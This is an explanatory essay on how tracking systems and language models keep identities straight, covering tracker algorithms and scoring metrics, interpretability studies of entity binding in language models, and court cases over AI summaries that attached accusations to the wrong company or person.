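The table doesn't record how the identities depend on each other. Suppose that three people either all kept their places or all moved round by one or two places, with equal probability. Each person then has a one-in-three chance of being on each track. The table would be exactly the same if all six arrangements were equally likely. But a sighting of Alice settles where Bob and Cathy are only in the first case. In the second, it leaves them at even odds. So the table can't always support an inference like the one that placed Alice and Cathy when Bob left the room.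 That inference worked only because the table gave Cathy zero probability of being on track 2. With only two people, the simple table loses no information. With more, adding the next components keeps probabilities for pairs, such as Alice on track 1 and Bob on track 2, but makes the table much larger.

Crossings cause no error in the parts that the method keeps, but sightings do. Combining a sighting with the table produces information about pairs of people, which the simplest version discards, and the loss can affect later updates. The approximation is least accurate when nearly all the probability lies on a few assignments, which is when an exact system would be close to certain. It can even produce impossible probabilities. In the room example, the simplest version gave Bob a probability of 11/9 of being on track 1 and Cathy a probability of −2/9. Huang and colleagues correct this by finding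 the nearest table that has no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1, which in this example was exactly the right table.

In a test with eight cameras, people crossed paths about as often as the cameras got a usable look at someone's colours. The Fourier method did poorly without the correction, as did identifying each person from the latest look alone. With the correction, the method was nearly as accurate as a benchmark program that received the true outcome of every crossing. Even the benchmark identified no more than about 60% of the tracks, because people's clothes looked too similar.

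Schaub approximates the same table by random sampling. The exact entries depend on the permanent of a matrix, which takes exponential time to compute exactly. Sampling can approximate the permanent much faster, with an error that shrinks as the program runs. The method is for objects that are now well apart, or for cases in which another filter has already dealt with the close passes.

A separate table for each moment also leaves out the links between moments. García-Fernández and colleagues show this with two targets that appear at the same time and follow clearly separate paths under a perfect sensor. A common type of filter gives the targets arbitrary labels, *a* and *b*, and at every moment it rates both ways of assigning the labels as equally likely. Paths built from those separate results could swap the targets' labels at every step. García-Fernández and colleagues instead estimate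 whole trajectories, so the links between moments are part of the estimate.

### Commit now or wait

The video tracker SORT and most of its descendants handle uncertainty in the simplest way, by choosing the best assignment in each frame and never revisiting it. This is fast, but as Adari (2026) observes in *ARC-SORT*, it forces the choice when one object is hiding the other and the evidence is worst.

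*Joint probabilistic data association* (JPDA) calculates a probability for each pairing of a track with a measurement, then moves each track towards a weighted average of the nearby measurements instead of assigning it just one. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) compared JPDA with firm assignment for tracking drones by laser scanner. JPDA cut the average number of identity switches from 4.4 to 1.6, while the main accuracy score fell only from 0.573 to 0.570. Neither method made any switches where the drones stayed more than five metres apart. These are small numbers from four scenarios, but they fit the theory that averaging should matter only when two assignments are nearly tied. However, JPDA cannot go back and correct an earlier mistake.

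*Multiple hypothesis tracking* keeps several possible histories and uses later measurements to rule some of them out. Ten ambiguous crossings of two objects produce 1,024 histories, so real systems keep only the best few. Huang and colleagues warn that the number worth keeping may grow exponentially with the number of objects. If the leading history changes, the labels on the operator's screen can jump. Crouse, Willett and Bar-Shalom (2011), in *Developing a Real-Time Track Display That Operators Do Not Hate*, devised a way to draw a single picture from such a tracker with less jitter and less switching. The steadier labels are easier to follow but can still be wrong.

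ARC-SORT, a tracker for sports broadcasts, postpones the decision only in doubtful cases. It identifies these cases by the *permutation margin*, which is the total score that an assignment would lose if two tracks exchanged their detections. In the example of A and B, the margin is 1.57 − 1.53 = 0.04. Trackers have already computed the scores, so the margin takes almost no extra computation, but most trackers discard it. ARC-SORT's own scores combine overlap with appearance and direction of movement, and it treats any pair with a margin below 0.2 as doubtful.

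When ARC-SORT finds such a pair, it assigns the labels provisionally, saves a description of each person's appearance before the crossing, and keeps tracking. In every later frame where both people are visible, it scores how well each person matches the description saved under each label. It adds the two scores for the present labels and subtracts the two for the exchanged labels. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.62 for the present labels and 0.66 and 0.64 for the exchanged ones, that frame contributes 1.22 − 1.30 = −0.08. This is weak evidence of a swap, but ten such frames give −0.8. The tracker waits until 30 frames after the last doubtful moment, a little over a second of video. If the total is then below −0.5 and comes from more than four frames, it exchanges the two labels, once. It leaves the position estimates unchanged because only the labels were in doubt.

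Adari first ran the tracker with the correction switched off to count the doubtful cases. There were about 3 per video in SportsMOT, a collection of basketball, football and volleyball clips, and about 26 per video in DanceTrack, which shows groups of dancers in similar clothes. Half lasted no more than one frame. With the correction on, the overall tracking score, HOTA, rose from 80.8 to 81.8 on the SportsMOT test videos and from 61.1 to 62.1 on the DanceTrack test videos. The correction produced the SportsMOT gain by swapping labels only 95 times in 150 videos.

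Checking the individual exchanges against the true identities gave more mixed results. On the sports videos used for development, the tracker made 25 exchanges. Of these, 11 were correct, none were shown to be wrong, and 14 could not be judged because people were too hidden. On the dance videos it made 88, of which 11 were verifiably correct, 24 were verifiably wrong and 53 could not be judged. Adari attributes this to dancers crossing so often that the check becomes unreliable, and relies on the rise in the overall score instead. That may be right, since the score did rise on videos the tracker had never seen. But an overseer usually needs to know whether a particular correction is right, and the dance figures give no reason to trust any particular one.

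Waiting a second also doesn't help when someone disappears for ten seconds. In the football clips, 64% of the identity switches followed a gap of more than 20 frames, nearly always because the camera had panned away from the player. Trackers usually reject a match if the returning player is far from where their earlier speed and direction would have taken them. After several seconds that prediction is useless, so the tracker rejects correct matches. When Adari removed this rule and matched players by appearance alone, HOTA on the development videos rose from 79.2 to 84.1, a much larger gain than delayed correction gave. This step needs the whole recording, so it can't be used live.

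### How scores hide a swap

*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) divides tracking errors into three kinds. A tracker can miss an object or report one that isn't there, place an object slightly wrong, or link the wrong detections over time. Only the last is an identity error, and common tracking scores differ widely in how much weight they give it.

A score based only on position does not penalize an identity swap. It measures the distance from each real object to the nearest or best-fitting estimate, and after a swap there is still an estimate at every object's position.

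MOTA, for *multiple object tracking accuracy*, counts identity switches along with missed and invented objects. *Real-time Multi-Object Tracking Based on Bi-directional Matching* (2023) gives the formula as

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + switches) / (true objects, summed over all frames).

A switch counts once, in the frame where a person's track number changes. The wrong labels in all the frames after it cost nothing.

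*MOTChallenge* (2020) explains that IDF1 pairs each real trajectory with one track over the whole video, choosing the pairs that coincide for longest, and then measures how many detections agree with that pairing. HOTA instead starts from each correct detection, takes all the moments when either that person or that track number appears, and calculates the share in which the two appear together. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) writes this share as TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA), where TPA is the number of moments when they appear together, FNA is the number of the person's other moments, and FPA is the number of the track number's other moments. When detection is perfect, HOTA is the square root of the average share.

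Suppose two people appear in all 100 frames of a video and the tracker finds both perfectly in every frame, for a total of 200 detections. If the tracker swaps their labels after frame 50 and never swaps them back, there are two switches, and MOTA is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. IDF1 is 0.50, because each track matches its person for half of the video. For HOTA, each detection's person and label appear together in 50 frames, the person has the other label in 50, and the label is on the other person in 50. The share together is 50/150, or 1/3, and because detection is perfect, HOTA is the square root of that share, 0.58. The table adds some variations, and its last column gives the share of frames in which the labels match the ones the two people had at the start.

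| What happens | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Swap after frame 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Swap after frame 50, corrected after frame 60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 90% |
| Swap after frame 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 10% |
| Names reversed before the first frame | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

MOTA is lower for the tracker that corrects its mistake than for the one that doesn't, because the correction counts as two more switches. ARC-SORT's delayed corrections also raised its switch count on the sports test, from 1,238 to 1,414, while its IDF1 and HOTA improved, so anyone judging it by the number of switches would have turned the corrections off.

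Trackers with the same MOTA score can differ widely in how well they preserve identities. In Adari's comparison on the dance videos, SORT and a recent trained tracker called TDLP used the same detections and both scored 91.8 for MOTA. SORT scored 47.9 for HOTA, while TDLP scored 70.1. On the part of HOTA that measures identity alone, SORT scored 31.2 and TDLP 59.6.

Even HOTA is an average, and it can barely change when what matters is how long errors last. Ju and colleagues' correction for overlapping people raised HOTA on one standard test only from 66.94 to 66.95. They therefore also measured how long identity errors lasted, and report that about 30% of these errors were long-term switches, well below the share for other online trackers. For someone who has to act on a label, an error that lasts half a second is a very different problem from one that lasts until the end of the recording.

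The bottom rows of the table show that IDF1 and HOTA measure whether a track number stays with the same person, not whether the name attached to the number is right. If the names are reversed from the start, every score is perfect. A swap after frame 10 leaves the names wrong for 90% of the video, but it gets the same IDF1 and HOTA scores as a swap that the tracker corrects within ten frames.

This matters in systems where a person names the targets at the start. *OmniGlimpse* (2026), which follows chosen people through several cameras, acknowledges that its scores measure consistency and don't require the original name at every match. Its cross-camera test counts a person as correctly matched if both views give the same label, even if that label belongs to somebody else. To test the names, an evaluator would have to compare each label with an independent record of who was there, as in the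 table's last column.

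## How do language models link facts to entities, and why do the links fail?

Engineers write the step that assigns measurements to objects in a tracking system, so they can inspect it. A language model instead learns its own way of linking facts to entities during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what it learned. They know a fair amount about how small and medium-sized models look up facts in short, artificial texts, but much less about what the largest models do with real documents.

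### Changing a model's activations

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. It revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a process called *attention* can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from later to earlier. The model uses the last token's final vector to give every possible next token a probability. The vectors it computes along the way are called *activations*.

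Suppose a model reads a text that mentions a green square and a blue circle, followed by a question about the circle's colour. Even if each vector represented its own word perfectly, the model could not answer from that alone, because the same four words also describe a blue square and a green circle. The activations must also record which colour belongs to which shape.

Researchers look for the link by changing the model's activations, a method called *activation patching*. They run the model on a second text, about a red triangle and a yellow star, and save the vector for "red". Then they run the first text again, replacing the vector for "green" with the saved one. If the model answers that the square is red, it was using that vector to find the square's colour. If it still answers "green", it gets the colour from somewhere else. Patching gives stronger evidence than finding information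 in a vector, because a model may not use everything its vectors contain.

### Tags that link pairs

Feng and Steinhardt did this with LLaMA 30B, using people and countries instead of shapes and colours. The patched model's answers were equivalent to saying that the square was red and the circle still blue. They also altered the model's information about each word's position, moving the two colours past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply pairing words that were close together.

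They concluded that the model adds matching tags, called *binding IDs*, to the vectors of a shape and its colour. In simplified form, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ as the tags for the first and second colour:

vector for "green" = *f*(green) + *c*₁

vector for "blue" = *f*(blue) + *c*₂

The shapes have their own tags, *s*₁ and *s*₂. To find the circle's colour, the model looks for the colour whose tag matches *s*₂.

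If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the colours. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *c*₂ − *c*₁ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular words cancelled out. Adding it to the first vector and subtracting it from the second gives each vector the other's tag. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text after this swap.

| What the researchers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
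|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, so the model gave each person the other's country even though the names and countries in the text stayed the same. Exchanging both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

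The tags also have to be far enough apart. When the researchers moved two of them close together in a smaller LLaMA model, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. Tags seem to be fairly general. In a test with three person-country pairs, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the test's own tags and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are not the only way a model can link a fact to an entity.

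### The order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of what distinguishes one tag from another is the order in which a text mentions things. They gave the model Llama 2 7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes. One began with coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. In the model's middle layers, the vectors for the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention. Dai and colleagues call this order information an *ordering ID*.

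They then moved the vector for Box Z along that direction in equal steps and asked the model what the box contained. Before the vector was moved, the model answered coffee. After one step it answered the stone, and after two, the map. The third step gave the map again instead of the coat in the fourth box, and the fourth step gave the string in the fifth. The order seems to lie on a continuous scale where each place in the list covers a range, so a step can stay within the same range or skip one.

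Putting "I will find out that" in front of the list moves every box several tokens to the right but doesn't change their order. When the researchers tried fillers of different lengths, the direction followed the order of the boxes, not their positions in the text.

In another test, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with nothing inside anything. The ordering information remained almost as strong, so it encodes that the coffee and Box Z both came first, not that the coffee is *in* Box Z. Order is enough in a tidy list where the first object goes with the first box. But real documents often mention a server, digress to another one and then return to the first, and these experiments did not cover such texts.

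### Three ways to find an answer

When a list has only two or three pairs, looking up an entity by its position explains a model's answers well. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found two further mechanisms. For example, a model might read that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then be asked what Ann loves.

The *positional* mechanism uses Ann's place in the first pair to retrieve the drink or food from that pair. The *lexical* mechanism uses the name "Ann" to retrieve whatever goes with it. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the word "ale" and leads back to it. All three give "ale", so you can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

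To separate the mechanisms, the researchers changed the question to "What does Tim love?" and prepared a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. After this change, each mechanism leads to a different word.

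| What the copied vector contains | What it picks out in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | Joe's pair | Jam |
| Lexical: Ann | Ann's pair | Ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's pair, as before | Tea |

The researchers tested whether the vector contained a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. They replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which did not appear in the first. If the vector had contained the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they copied the vector one layer later. So the earlier vector contained a pointer to a word, and the pointer failed when the word was missing.

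Models need the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a model processes "Tim loves tea", it can store a pointer to Tim in the vector for "tea", but it can't add tea to the vector for "Tim", which comes earlier. To answer "Who loves tea?", it can follow the pointer from "tea" to Tim. In the experiments, models relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical mechanism when it came last, which fits this explanation.

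Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and the other about musicians, and two of the models did eight more. With 20 groups in a list, position almost completely determined the altered answers at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the one that position indicated, as if position gave the model only an approximate location.

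A simple formula reproduces this behaviour. Each item *i* in the list gets a score:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and the *w*s are the strengths of the mechanisms. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p* with width *σ*, which is greatest around the middle of the list. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore favours *p* and the items near it, whereas the other two each favour a single item. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the formula's predictions for a small Gemma model scored about 0.95. Position alone, with no bell curve, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by assuming every item to be equally likely.

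A made-up example shows how this could lead to a misbinding. An administrator asks for the status of the tenth server in a list of twenty. Position gives the tenth server a score of 2.0 and its two neighbours 1.8 each, and the lexical mechanism adds 3.0 to the tenth server's score. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Counting only these three servers, the tenth has a probability of about 92%. This falls to 62% if the lexical mechanism adds only 1.0, and to 38% if it adds nothing. The most likely mistake is then to report a neighbour's status, which is a real status from the same list.

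The 20% figure comes from runs in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues deliberately set the mechanisms against each other, so it is not an accuracy rate. In ordinary text the mechanisms point to the same item, and when the researchers made two of them do so in the altered runs, the model consistently chose that item. In one experiment, a small Gemma model answered 98% of questions correctly before the researchers intervened.

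The lexical mechanism lost influence when the researchers lengthened the text, to about 10,000 tokens at most, by putting meaningless sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Position also became so vague that it gave almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents, although the experiment didn't test that directly. Similar names, such as "backup-01" and "backup-10" for two servers, might also weaken the lexical mechanism, but the experiment used distinct names throughout and so didn't test this.

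### How many links can a model hold?

Some models' accuracy drops sharply after only a few pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models a list that assigned a task to each entity, then some distracting text, then a question about one entity. They measured how long the list had to be before accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance (4%) and the model's accuracy with a single pair. For a model that gets 96% right with one pair, the midpoint is 50%.

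Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Size did not always help. Pythia, an older family, stayed between 3 and 6 as its models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a newer Qwen model with 3 billion reached 24. But the ranges for older and newer training methods overlapped, and in a finer test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, size predicted capacity and the training method had no detectable effect.

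A model with a capacity of 16 has lost about half of its ability to recall a given pair by the time the list has 16 pairs. These capacities are too high to be safe working limits, since an administrator with 16 servers would want the model to get nearly all of them right.

### When the facts change

The facts in the lists so far don't change, but a server due for deletion on Tuesday may be safe on Wednesday. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked at whether language models keep anything like a tracker's running estimates of each entity's state. Their texts described seven boxes and then gave instructions to add, remove or move objects.

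If a model kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes, its activations at the end of the text should show where every object was. The researchers tried to read these locations with *probes*, small classifiers trained on the activations of CodeLlama 13B. For the objects mentioned in the text, the probes found the right location less than 30% of the time. Other probes, which only had to tell whether an object was in the box that the question was about, were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model apparently collects the relevant facts when a question requires them, rather than keeping a running record.

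It handled removals more crudely. "Remove the pill from Box 0" adds a tag to the word "pill" that makes the model less likely to mention a pill, whichever box the question is about. In the usual test, each object appears in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

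| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The example with two pills is the most worrying for records of similar things. By analogy, an assistant could read that someone had deleted Elm's backup and leave out Ash's backup as well. The researchers checked their explanation by erasing the removal tag. This restored the second pill in 73% of the examples where CodeLlama had dropped it. The same change worked in only 24% of the peach examples, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

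### When prior knowledge overrides the document

Training gives a model no information about which box contains the coffee, but it does provide information about famous people and places, which can compete with the text in the prompt. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary of a student's work. The student wrote that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary places him in ancient China. What the summary says about Confucius is true, but a teacher who relied on it would wrongly think the student had described him correctly.

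Li and colleagues measured this by altering names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In one version, GPT-4o replaced each name with a similar one of the same kind, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In the other version, a program added random noise to the name's vector in a smaller model and substituted the nearest word in that model's vocabulary. Eight models then summarised the texts, and a program checked which names appeared. These are the results for GPT-4o.

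| Name in the summary | Similar name substituted | Nearest word substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Only the substitute | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Only the original | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The rates at which the original name came back look low because summaries leave out most names. Among cases where at least one of the two names appeared, GPT-4o restored the original in about 10% when the replacement was a similar name and 32% when it was the nearest word. The nearest word may often have looked like a typing error, which would make the model more likely to correct it.

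GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the nearest-word substitutions in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may attend more to the beginning, or that Wikipedia puts its main facts there. But summaries also mention early names far more often. With the same adjustment, which counts only names that appeared in the summary in either form, the rates were about 41% and 21%, so the early rate was about twice the late rate rather than nearly twelve times.

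Li and colleagues describe their treatment of repeated names inconsistently, and they may have altered only the first mention. If so, a model could have found the original name further down the page, without prior knowledge. When they excluded repeated names, the restoration rate for similar names in the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Restoration still occurred, but the main figures may overstate how much of it came from the model's memory.

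Larger models restored more names than smaller ones in the same family. With nearest words, GPT-4o restored names about twice as often as GPT-4o mini. However, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate in that test, 7.7%. Telling GPT-4.1 to use only the given text cut its rate from over 5% to under 2.5%, so the instruction is worth including but can't guarantee a faithful summary.

Some corrections are harmless because the reader can see them. If a text called Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, a summary that read "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro" would alert the reader to a disagreement, but a summary that silently replaced Kilimanjaro with Everest would not.

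### Do the largest models make the same mistakes?

Researchers need access to a model's activations to run these interventions, so they have mostly used open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial models. Evidence about those commercial models comes mainly from their answers.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that newer models do much better on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To work out what Bob prepares, a model has to link "food" to both people in different ways, and do the same for "drinks". Qwen3 32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models often failed too, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models of late 2025, mostly succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence, so the compressed grammar caused the difficulty.

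Bogdan and Lindsey found that in Qwen3 32B, the vectors for one character also contained traits of the previous one. The model used this information to tell who came after whom, but not to answer which character was tall. A model can therefore contain the right link and fail to use it. They had the models answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. A model that reasons in writing could split the sentence into four simple ones and avoid the problem.

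Larger models also track entities better in stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that people and models both get worse at following characters and objects as the situation becomes more complex, and that large enough models are more accurate than people. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that even frontier reasoning models lost accuracy on long sequences of the harder kinds of state change. Those tests used formal problems, which may be harder than following the status of a few servers.

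The failure rates of small models are a poor guide to those of current models. CodeLlama 13B lost track of the peach 62% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, almost never did. The mechanisms may carry over better, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the three retrieval mechanisms in every model they tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But newer models succeed on the Alice and Bob sentences, which suggests that they may have acquired other methods as well. A small Gemma model relies less on position in the middle of a list of 20, but this doesn't show that a frontier model fails there.

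### How far does the comparison with trackers go?

Trackers and language models can both rely on position, and both have trouble when positions are hard to tell apart. When objects pass close to each other, a tracker can end up with two nearly tied assignments. Similarly, LLaMA could not reliably choose between two answers when two binding IDs lay close together. In both cases, the mistake is likely to involve a neighbour.

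A tracker uses physical position, so two ships are hard to tell apart when they are near each other. For a language model, though, position is largely a place in the text, so Ash and Elm can be hard to tell apart when they are next to each other in a list, even if they are on different continents.

Trackers also usually assign identities jointly, while the experiments on language models test one entity at a time, so a model can assign the same fact to two entities. Suppose a model is asked separately about two servers with different statuses. For each server, it has an 80% chance of giving the correct status and otherwise gives the other server's. If the two answers are independent, the model gets both right 64% of the time, swaps them 4% of the time, and gives both servers the same status 32% of the time, which an administrator might notice. When the model writes a full summary, however,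 its second answer can depend on its first. If it avoids repeating a status, one wrong answer could lead to a complete swap. The experiments do not show how often this happens.

Errors also persist differently in trackers and language models. A swap becomes part of a tracker's estimates, while a language model that doesn't keep a running record can reread the original text for each question. But if the model writes a wrong summary, that summary becomes part of the text it reads, and later answers may draw on it.

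The most important difference for an overseer is whether the uncertainty is visible. A tracker that scores assignments can compute the permutation margin, which shows how close its choice was. A language model also computes probabilities, and someone with access to them could compare the summary it wrote with a version in which Ash and Elm are swapped. That comparison would be harder to interpret than a tracker's margin, because the probabilities also depend on the wording. But the administrator normally sees only the text, and a model can write "Ash is due for deletion" whether it gave "due for deletion" a probability of 51% or 99%.

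## How do AI summaries mix up people and organisations?

The experiments on binding used short texts with distinct names. An AI summary may combine web pages by several authors about different companies with similar names, and the reader sees only the finished paragraph. In 2026 a German court examined two such summaries almost line by line.

### A publisher "also known as" another company

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In January 2026, when anyone typed its name into Google's search box, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". People who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages and displays with the search results. The publishing house and a subsidiary took Google to court. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of the interim injunction they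 wanted, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

LG München I reproduced both overviews in its ruling. The first, from 20 January, began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and unanswered letters. According to the overview, the firm also used different names to make itself harder to identify, and the examples given included two outside companies, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. The second overview, six days later, called the shop "Verlagshaus24 (also known as Medienverlag24)". It also listed unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that many customers couldn't remember.

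Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about another company. The court found that this article didn't mention the publishers and that none of the linked pages connected them with the outside companies. The publishers gave a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no real evidence of one. The claim about bills after phone calls is the clearest example of a fact attached to the wrong company, because the court traced it to the law firm's article.

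Some of the other accusations may have come from the publishers' own customers. Google submitted online reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions, poor service and name changes. The court accepted that some claims in the overview might have come from such reviews, but prohibited them anyway because Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users could not prove this. The overview therefore probably combined one company's invoices with complaints about another's customer service. This would have made it more convincing, since readers who had had trouble with a subscription would recognise part of the description.

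The ruling doesn't explain how the model mixed up the two companies. Their similar names are the obvious possible cause, since both contain "Verlag", the German for "publisher", and end in 24. The search terms may also have contributed, because adding "scam" to a shop's name favours pages about scams. If few pages accuse that shop, the best matches may be warnings about shops with similar names, which the model then has to turn into an answer about one company. Later overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company, so Google's system could sometimes distinguish them.

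### Why the court rejected "check the links"

German law is more lenient with companies that help people find other people's statements than with companies that make their own. An ordinary search engine has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover its overviews because they automatically display information from other sites. The court disagreed because the overviews had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Vetrugno calls this authorship rather than retrieval in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*.

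At the hearing, Google also argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

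The defence is especially weak against misbinding. A reader who clicked on the link would have found a genuine warning about the billing practices described in the overview. Only the company's name would have been different, and the reader would have expected that because the overview used the words "also known as".

If a reader notices that the linked page doesn't support an AI Overview, that is only weak evidence that the overview is wrong. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times. The analysis found that AI Overviews gave correct answers 91% of the time, but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of those correct answers. Out of 100 answers, about 51 would therefore be correct but unsupported. Even if all nine wrong answers were also unsupported, only 15% of the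 unsupported answers would be wrong.

The court thought Google was in a better position to check, because it could compare each overview with the pages behind it. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. They emailed Google on 2 February, and it replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but said a search on 10 February still produced much the same overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

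The publishers also had nobody else to sue, because neither the law firm nor the other sites had written anything false about them. An AI summary can combine accurate sources into a false accusation, and then only the company that produced the summary can be held responsible.

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One was about a claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court didn't consider harmful enough to make Google prove it. The other was about a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court wrote that this claim appeared in neither overview, but that seems to be a mistake, since the last sentence of the first overview, as printed in the ruling, contains almost the same words.

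Google told The Decoder on 11 June that the decision was not yet final. Four days later, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the company was set to appeal. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may consider the question through a different case. Vetrugno notes that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case under competition law.

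### The right name in the wrong role

In August 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau had been a court reporter for years, and Copilot had attributed to him the crimes of defendants whose trials he had covered. It also gave out his address and phone number.

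Copilot described a real event but changed Martin Bernklau's part in it. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, call this a *role* error. They use *identity* error for cases where a model confuses people with the same or similar names, which Copilot hadn't done here. Their other example of a role error is Brian Hood, who exposed a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank. A model said he had been convicted in it.

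Bernklau's case also fits the broad definition of misbinding, because the convictions were true of other people. But the two kinds of error need different checks. In the Munich case, a search of the law firm's article for "Verlagshaus24" would have found nothing, which would have been a reason for suspicion. A search of Bernklau's court reports would have found both his name and the crimes. To spot that error, a checker has to understand that the name above an article is the writer's.

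In Nieman Lab, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne suggests that the model had learned to associate Bernklau's name with the vocabulary of the trials he covered. This is plausible, because a defendant might appear in only a few reports while the reporter's name is on all of them. But Thorne only presumes that the articles were in the training data, and Copilot also cites web pages. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* notes that most of the cited pages were irrelevant. They included a video about the Nuremberg trials, and only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's. Whatever the cause, heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that the same error could affect lawyers and judges, since their work also puts their names next to other people's crimes.

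According to heise online, the accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but Copilot repeated them a few days later. Bernklau also filed a criminal complaint, which prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue because no real person had written the accusations.

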